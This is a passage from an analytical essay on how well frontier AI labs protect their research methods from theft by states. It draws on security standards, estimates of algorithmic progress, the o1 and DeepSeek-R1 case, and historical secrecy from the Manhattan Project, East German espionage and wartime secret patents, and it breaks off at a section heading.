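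The most detailed current plan for stopping states relies on this difference. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for the fifth level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. They want labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they and their companies don't necessarily endorse all of it.

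Under the draft, a lab would do its development work on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights of its most dangerous models within that network in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility and able to run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent weights from being stolen "even if other security measures fail".

That last safeguard gives an idea almost no protection. Dean puts a model's weights at two terabytes and valuable research at one kilobyte. At those sizes, a thief limited to 63 kilobytes a second would need a year to steal the weights but only about a sixtieth of a second to steal the research.

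Research that doesn't need direct access to the weights would take place outside the enclaves, in secure offices that could be in several cities. The isolated network, guarded rooms and vetted colleagues would still protect ideas there, but the strongest barrier would not. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research among the assets that a lab must protect, but their building requirements depend on whether the lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. A lab could therefore design its buildings to protect its weights and leave its methods more exposed.

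They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough to stop a top state without the government's help. This uncertainty is more serious for insights than for weights, because a lab can require two people to approve any operation on a weights file but has no such control over what a researcher remembers.

The plan to activate strong security within six months also suits weights better than ideas. A lab can tighten its defences just before it trains a dangerous model, but by then a spy may already have the method.

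### Where the labs stand

No frontier lab appears to have published an insight security level for itself. RAND introduced the scale in July 2026, so labs have had little time to adopt it, but their public commitments also focus mainly on protecting model weights.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about its security. According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 Risk Report says its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. The admission is credible, because a company has little to gain from telling customers that a state could steal from it. The claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their defences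 and would rather not look uniquely vulnerable.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April it had decided its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Blocking traffic could also make it harder to copy research code from the clusters, but neither of these access and network changes prevents a researcher from describing a method in casual conversation.

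Anthropic lists its next targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By 1 January 2027, it also wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. This second goal may be more useful for protecting insights because it deals with insiders. Outsiders can judge the plan only in outline, because Anthropic has redacted the public version, partly to protect its intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers.

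Anthropic's experiments with isolation show how far it is from the top security levels. *Previous goals*, its archive of earlier targets, includes a February 2026 plan to simulate a secure research environment at very small scale, with isolated networks and matching physical security, and to measure the effect on productivity. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and run some of its work in them, but had put little effort into physical security. It planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, which would protect model weights more than research.

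Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommended RAND's security level 4, with protection even against a lab's own chief executive. The recommendation does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level by a particular date, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts its recommendations for the industry and its own roadmap in separate sections.

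*Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires extra security controls during development for any model that reaches or is likely to reach "Critical" capability, even if the company never releases it. The essay criticises OpenAI for giving few details of these controls. The requirement depends on what a model can do, so a new way to halve the cost of training would not trigger it unless the resulting model met that threshold.

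The same essay estimates that frontier companies are at roughly level 3 on RAND's 2024 scale, though it notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one level 4 measure, a strict list of the programs that may run on certain machines. The estimate is an outsider's reading of public documents. If it is right, the labs can be no higher than level 3 for insights, because each insight level includes the corresponding protections for weights. At level 3, they would be prepared for a criminal gang with $1 million, but not for the operations that a leading state can run 100 times a year.

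That suggests p is high for any insight that a state has identified and badly wants. But p may be much lower for the many lesser methods a lab also withholds, since even a large intelligence service has to choose its targets.

A proper audit could replace some of this guesswork, but the field has no agreed way to conduct one. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, who ranked developing audit methods seventh in importance among measures to improve AI security. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage first. Gekker and colleagues wrote that labs face state threats that "exceed what any single company can address alone".

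This isn't fully independent support for RAND's conclusions, because Steratore, Brass-Gershovich and Nevo worked on both studies. Three other contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI labs and could profit from more audits. They disclosed this, and RAND asked its reviewers to check whether it had influenced the recommendations.

Specialists who have put dates on the problem don't expect a quick solution. Dean forecast that the leading American company would reach the top security level for insights only in 2028. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort to reach that level, which implies that he doesn't expect companies to manage it alone. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the SL5 draft's first author, describes her group as trying to "increase the probability" that labs are safe from state attacks by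 2028. All three work on AI security or forecast it professionally, so they may be more inclined than most to think the threat is severe. But none had an obvious reason to make the labs' progress look slower than it is.

Labs may also need stronger defences over time. Nevo warned that AI would increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND defines its attackers by what a given number of people can do. If AI lets ten people do the work of 100, criminals will be able to mount attacks that once required a state, and a lab that has not improved its defences will have dropped a security level.

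## How long a secret stays useful to a rival

When a state steals a lab's method, the harm depends on how much sooner the state gets the method than it would have otherwise. For most improvements in AI training, the difference seems to be months. A few large advances have stayed useful for years, but rivals can catch up quickly even on those once a product shows that they work.

### Rediscovery and replacement

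A method stays useful as a secret until others discover it or something better replaces it. Nothing has yet replaced the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so if Google had kept it secret, the main danger would have been others rediscovering it. The prompt "Let's think step by step" lost much of its value because labs learned to train models that reason without it.

Count the months from the day a lab discovers a method. Suppose a spy gets it after T months, the spy's country would have found it alone after R months, and that country will have something better after S months. The theft then gains this many months of use:

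min(R, S) − T

If R is 10, S is 6 and T is 2, the gain is four months. If the spy needs seven months instead, the theft comes too late to help. S depends on the methods the rival has, not the lab's. A lab with a better secret method may think the old one obsolete, but a rival with neither would still want to steal it.

### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate of the pace comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard formula for a model's error, L:

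L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each weight and each piece of data more effective every year, and estimated by how much. They found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the requirement fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. RAND's threefold figure is this estimate, rounded.

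The estimate covers only pretraining, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. Ho and colleagues also warned that their method is unreliable for short periods or particular innovations, so their average is a poor guide to how long any one secret stays useful.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much computing power each saved. Most saved less than half, and together all the improvements tested saved less than 90%. The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one.

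Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing power of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes, both public, produced 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added. They were the transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, for increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. The exact figures are shaky because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and frontier models have many thousands of times more. But if the pattern is right, most secret improvements are worth little and a very few are worth a great deal.

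A lab may also struggle to tell how much an improvement matters, because one that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test. The lab might then publish something vital or spend years guarding something trivial. A thief with little computing power also gains less from the big advances. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from a decade of progress at perhaps 20-fold for a very small training run.

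*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for this pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected to have ever more computing power. If so, a country short of chips might develop different methods, and some American secrets would fit its needs poorly.

A third study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), tried to measure how much companies gain from methods their competitors lack. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of each score came from computing power, progress shared across the field, and lasting differences between companies. Over the period, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times more computing power, a little over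 threefold a year, which is close to the older estimate.

The companies' own advantages mattered mainly for small, efficient models. At the frontier, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. Company advantages include better data and engineering as well as secret algorithms, so even the remaining 10–20% overstates what a thief could gain by stealing methods. However, the study can't detect a secret that gives a company a brief lead and then spreads, because by the end of the period it would look like shared progress.

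### What a four-month lead is worth

At a threefold gain a year, a lead of m months in methods is worth this many times more computing power:

3^(m/12)

If a technique halves the computing power needed for training, setting the formula equal to 2 gives m = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months of average progress.

How hard a technique is to rediscover can matter more than how good it is. Stealing the technique helps a rival only for as long as the rival would have needed to find it alone, which could be more or less than 7.6 months. If the rival would have needed four months, doubled efficiency would let it do the work of 20,000 chips with 10,000 for those four months, a gain of 40,000 chip-months. If it would have needed two years, the gain from the same technique would be 240,000 chip-months.

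The table shows what leads of different lengths are worth at the two estimated rates of progress.

| Lead in methods | Value at 2.1 times a year | Value at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times the computing power | 1.4 times |
| 7.6 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 4.4 times | 9 times |

Aschenbrenner valued American secrets much more highly, mostly because he assumed a lead of several years. At the slower rate, a technique that halves computing needs is worth about 11 months of progress instead of 7.6. So if algorithms improve more slowly than people think, a general lead is worth less, but rivals need longer to match a single good technique by other means.

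These calculations assume that progress is smooth, but labs train their biggest models in runs that can last months. A rival that gets a method four months earlier might be able to use it in a whole generation of models, or might gain little because those months fall between two runs.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models provide a real-world test of rediscovery. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 with open weights 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the same lag for R1 from test scores. DeepSeek had put a preview version online in November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

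OpenAI kept its training recipe secret but disclosed that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also reported that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think, and it published several complete chains of thought as examples. A competitor therefore knew which approach worked and that it justified using a lot of computing power.

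DeepSeek also had a suitable method of its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

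If one answer out of four is right, it scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one and less likely to write answers like the others. Scoring answers this way saves the expense of running a second large model to judge how well the first model is doing.

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that this method, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, raised an experimental model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The finished R1, trained further to make its writing more readable, scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

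OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, but DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data included web pages containing answers generated by those models. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, so copying it directly would have been difficult, but copying from other models could still have helped.

The cost of R1 is also disputed. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. R1 is therefore weak evidence that a small team with a few chips can reproduce a frontier method.

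The 130 days are also an imperfect measure of how long independent discovery takes, because they begin with OpenAI's announcement and OpenAI must have found the method earlier. If OpenAI had kept the model itself secret, DeepSeek would have had less reason to bet on the approach and might have taken longer. But DeepSeek's publication in February 2024 suggests that it was already heading in this direction.

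Reasoning spread quickly for such a large advance. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth as much as ten times more computing power in pretraining, though reasoning models cost more to run. By the formula above, that is about 25 months of average progress, but a rival publicly matched it after about four months. Ordinary improvements don't always spread faster. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek didn't match it until V3 that December, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI.

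### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Current lags are easiest to measure for open-weight models, since anyone can test them. Raschka counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model with the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag of Chinese open-weight models doesn't hold for all open-weight models.

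Other researchers have used different tests. The research group Epoch AI took an average for 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separated tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

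| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

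The lag is longer on private tests, which suggests that public tests may understate it. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a company trying to catch up has a strong incentive to do well on famous tests. The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures.

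A lab's lag in models may be longer or shorter than its lag in knowledge. American labs may have reached the same scores months earlier with models they hadn't released, as Raschka notes, so their lead in methods could be longer than the table suggests. A company that catches up through distillation may also have a good model without knowing how its competitor built the original. But a Chinese lab might understand every important method and still have a weaker model because it has fewer chips.

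RAND's figures show how easily chips could account for the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put growth in the computing power used to train frontier models at about five times a year, on top of the threefold gain from algorithms. Together these multiply effective compute by 15 each year, so a lag of four months corresponds to this factor:

15^(4/12) ≈ 2.5

A lab with exactly the same methods as the leader, but only 40% of its computing power for training, would therefore trail by about four months, even though it would have no secrets left to steal from the leader.

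### A thief needs chips

The actual gap looks larger than 2.5 times, at least for Chinese-made chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the rooftop cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much.

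This compares two sites rather than two countries. Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese data centres might match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a company can spread its work over several sites. Comparing the main chip designers is more informative about supply and supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

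Chinese companies also use foreign chips, including smuggled ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of computing equipment at the Horinger site, so the restricted chips might need nearly nine times as much power, if both sources count it the same way. China's total computing capacity is therefore much larger than Huawei's output suggests, though outsiders don't know how much of it any one lab can use for training.

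A shortage of chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen method. Computing power explains most of the performance of frontier models, so a Chinese lab with an American lab's methods but a tenth of its chips would probably still trail it. But the Chinese lab could make better small models, since company know-how matters most for those, according to Mertens and colleagues.

But the same shortage can make theft more attractive. Barnett (2025) observes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms, and that some innovations require training large models. A lab short of chips can run fewer experiments, so it will take longer to find such a method alone, which raises R in the formula for months gained. A thief also doesn't have to run the experiments that failed. So export controls may reduce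 how much China can do with a stolen method while increasing the time China would have needed to develop it independently.

### A thief needs skill

Carrying out a stolen recipe takes some tacit knowledge, which engineers learn through practice and may never write down. For example, they learn which settings to try first and how to tell whether a sudden jump in error during training is harmless.

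Even published methods can be hard to use well. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with one well-known older optimizer when they processed text in large batches, but noted that other researchers had nearly closed the gap with its modern replacement by finding the right settings. The method was decades old and fully published, yet people were still learning how to use it. Results also vary within a single company. Mertens and colleagues found that some models were 41 times more efficient than others after allowing for developer and release date. This suggests that having a recipe doesn't guarantee a good result, although some of those models may have had specialised purposes that the test didn't measure.

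The need for tacit skill gives little protection against the strongest rivals. DeepSeek's engineers were able to use Muon and build R1, so they could presumably understand most of what they might steal. It protects much better against a country with no experienced lab.

### Staff who change employer

AI researchers change jobs often and take their tacit knowledge with them. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. People who leave can use their general skill and experience, but they are not allowed to take documents or use trade secrets, as xAI accused Xuechen Li of planning to do. Trade secrets are hard to separate from experience when an engineer remembers that a particular approach failed.

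Some of these moves are to China. In 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance to lead AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Neither move is evidence of theft, but someone who has trained frontier models can teach a new team things that stolen files would not contain.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly particular methods spread through job changes, but a hypothetical example shows why job changes matter. Suppose 30 people know a method and 10% of them leave for competitors each year. That is three people a year, so the first will leave after about four months on average. If only one in 20 of those who leave joins a Chinese company, it will take nearly seven years on average for someone to take the method directly to China.

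The wait becomes much shorter once the method has spread to other American labs. If five labs each have 30 people who know it, and staff leave at the same rates, someone will join a Chinese company after about 16 months on average. A lab can limit how many of its own employees know a method, but it can't control how many people a competitor tells after hiring one of them.

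## What earlier attempts at scientific secrecy achieved

Outsiders can't yet check what AI labs' secrecy has achieved, because the labs don't reveal what they know or what they have lost. Older cases are easier to judge, since governments on both sides have opened many of their archives. In 1940 American physicists kept a result about nuclear reactors secret from Germany, and German scientists then got it wrong. The much stricter secrecy of the Manhattan Project did not keep the design of the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. Economists have measured what East Germany gained from stolen technology and what the United States lost by making inventors keep their work secret.

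### Szilard's campaign for silence

Physicists announced the discovery of fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, at the start of 1939. If the split released new neutrons, these might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. When each fission causes k others on average, the number of fissions after n generations is:

kⁿ

The chain reaction grows only if k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is above 1. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by other atoms without causing fission, so whether the reaction could sustain itself depended heavily on how many neutrons each fission released. If each fission released two, half of them would have to cause another fission, compared with only 29% if it released 3.5.

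In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share such results privately instead of publishing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In the letter Weart describes, Szilard suggested only that physicists should perhaps take steps, and promised a cable if they agreed on any. No cable came for weeks, so the French group published its finding that fission did release neutrons.

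At the end of March, Szilard's friends formally proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. A rival group in Washington and leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. They also feared losing credit, and with it funding for research on nuclear power. An American press release seemed to have revealed the result already, though it described a different, harmless effect.

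One group's refusal ended the scheme. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their mistake made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about uranium, and Soviet scientists may have done the same.

### The graphite secret

American physicists went on publishing after war broke out in Europe. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This meant that reactors could use graphite, which is cheap, as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he did so after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too.

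German physicists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was very scarce, and never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. But the secrecy also misled French physicists who had escaped to England. They too preferred heavy water, and the British followed their lead.

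Broader censorship followed in June, after two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Louis Turner, a physicist who had, had just agreed to hold back a paper predicting the whole process. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who read them by post and withheld the sensitive ones. He expected to publish these later with their original dates, so that the scientists would get credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

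Secrecy about graphite probably kept Germany from building a working reactor, but it probably did not keep Germany from getting a bomb. The historian Wellerstein explains in *The Manhattan Project* that the German army reviewed the research in early 1942 and judged a bomb technically feasible. It decided against a major programme because of the expense, the risk and the time required, and because it expected to win the war soon. Wellerstein allows that a working reactor might have changed that decision, but he finds it hard to imagine Germany finishing a bomb in time for it to be useful.

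### Did the silence alert the Soviet Union?

There is decent evidence for part of the popular story that the censorship backfired because Soviet physicists noticed that American journals had stopped publishing nuclear research. Reviewing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls repeated Holloway's account that Georgii Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals. Flerov correctly concluded that America had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

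A second version concerns the lack of any American response to Flerov's own discovery. The bookseller Ptak traces it to a book by Herbert York, which reported the recollection of Igor Golovin. Golovin, an assistant to the Soviet bomb project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, called the missing response "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief that America was building a bomb. This recollection was relayed through several people, and Golovin didn't claim that the lack of response was decisive.

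Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference, because Soviet spies had by then obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. The silence was also not much of a secret. TIME reported at the time that two American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and noted that *The Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

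An AI lab that stopped publishing on one promising subject would send a similar signal. Labs that withhold nearly all their methods reveal less, because a rival can't tell which of the withheld methods are important.

### Spies inside the Manhattan Project

Military secrecy replaced the scientists' voluntary censorship as the government took over the research. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, describes a strict policy of compartmentalization. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was the only person who knew about all of it. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know, could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites. Scientists objected, and at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer insisted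 on weekly meetings where leading scientists could discuss one another's problems.

These rules kept most of the project's 125,000 staff ignorant of the design, but the spies who mattered most worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed on secrets. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that security officers tapped phones and read mail but "caught not one spy at Los Alamos". Fuchs and Hall seem to have acted largely out of political conviction, so screening for debt or expensive tastes would have missed them. Stricter vetting might have flagged Fuchs because he had been a Communist as a student in Germany.

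Secrecy also hindered the people it was supposed to help. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its report to the United States, where the chairman of the American uranium committee didn't pass it on. A British physicist had to travel there to find out why nothing was happening. President Roosevelt didn't hear the report's conclusions until October. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway says the report reached Moscow through a Soviet agent that same month.

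A country that steals a secret can lose much of the benefit by distrusting it. The Soviet Union did nothing with the report for about a year, because German troops were approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. When Kurchatov read it in late 1942, he recognised the work of very good physicists.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

American officials had expected secrecy and Soviet backwardness to delay a Soviet bomb for longer than they did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that Groves told the Senate a Soviet project working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years. Many of his scientists had met Soviet physicists before the war and thought more highly of them. According to Houghton, the American consensus by 1949 was that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but it tested one in August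 1949.

Historians are reluctant to say how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a company blog post, says one to two years but attributes the figure only to unnamed historians. Wellerstein considers the time saved very hard to quantify because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. They didn't fully trust the stolen information, and Kurchatov couldn't tell most of them where it came from. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly.

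The design was also only part of the job. Suppose a country needs D months to design a bomb and M months to make the plutonium or enriched uranium for it. If it works on both at once, it will have a bomb after this many months:

max(D, M)

If producing the material takes 48 months, a theft that cuts the design time from 60 months to 40 brings the bomb forward by only 12 months. If the country could have designed the bomb on its own in 45 months, the theft saves no time.

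The Soviet Union's great difficulty was obtaining uranium. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* notes that in June 1941 the country had no significant facilities for extracting uranium ore. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found 100 tons of hidden uranium oxide, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor. If the estimate for espionage is roughly right, that find may have helped the project as much as a large part of Fuchs's spying did.

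The hydrogen bomb offers a comparison, because its working design apparently never leaked. The table uses dates from Holloway's interview and Peierls's review.

| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | Lag | Help from spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years | Some |
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | A detailed design |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years | None known for the final design |

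The Soviet Union took longer to match the American atomic bomb, whose design it stole, than the hydrogen bomb, whose design it apparently worked out for itself. That doesn't mean spying was useless, since by the 1950s the Soviet Union had reactors, factories and experienced weapons designers. But keeping the hydrogen bomb design secret still gave the United States a lead of only about three years.

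In one case the stolen information may even have hindered Soviet work. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be a dead end. Soviet leaders set up two groups of physicists and showed the stolen material to only one of them. The other, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

Wellerstein believes that Groves and other well-informed generals never expected to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union forever. They wanted to make a Soviet bomb slower and more expensive to build. Secrecy probably did both, but nobody can say by how much, and access to uranium may have mattered more.

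### What stolen technology did for East Germany

One country's experience can't show how much theft usually helps. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses far more data, from a database of what informants sent to East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi. The database covers 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, or about 26 a day.

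Glitz and Meyersson tested whether East German industries that received more of this information caught up faster with the same industries in West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and equipment can't explain. Economists often write it as A in this formula, where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is a constant:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

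A stolen production method raises productivity by letting a factory produce more with the same workers and machines. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

That is a large effect for a spy service, but East Germany still remained far behind West Germany. ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, put West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. The newer estimate implies that it would have been about 4.2 times without espionage. The earlier version also put the return on spending at more than 500 to 1 and found a much larger effect in electronics.

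Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. Industries whose technology was closer to West Germany's gained most, which fits the view that secrets are most useful to someone nearly able to discover them.

The main difficulty with such a study is that spies don't choose industries at random. If the Stasi concentrated on industries the government was already trying to modernise, those industries would have made some of their progress anyway. Productivity in a planned economy is also hard to measure. Theft may weaken a country's own research, since engineers who expect to receive foreign designs have less reason to develop their own. An estimate based on productivity includes any such damage that showed up by 1989, but the long-term effect can't be observed because East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

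### Secret patents in the Second World War

Secrecy also affects the country that keeps the secrets. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent and Trademark Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Gross (2019) explains in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* that an order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so researchers can compare inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time.

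ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) highlights one such comparison from Gross's paper. Later patents cited secret inventions 15% more often if they dated from 1945 than if they dated from 1940. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for about five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months, so each extra year of secrecy was associated with very roughly 3% fewer citations. Part of the difference may have arisen because inventors were working on different things at the end of the war. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, since engineers can learn from an invention without citing it.

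*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) found that companies that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, 15 years after the orders ended. They may have moved their research elsewhere or continued it without applying for patents. Secrecy also made it harder to sell products based on the inventions and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them.

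Gross concluded that the policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. Keeping it from foreign spies was harder, because they didn't have to rely on published patents. A study of patents can measure how much secrecy hindered other inventors much better than it can measure what secrecy kept from Germany or Japan.

### Which lessons apply to AI

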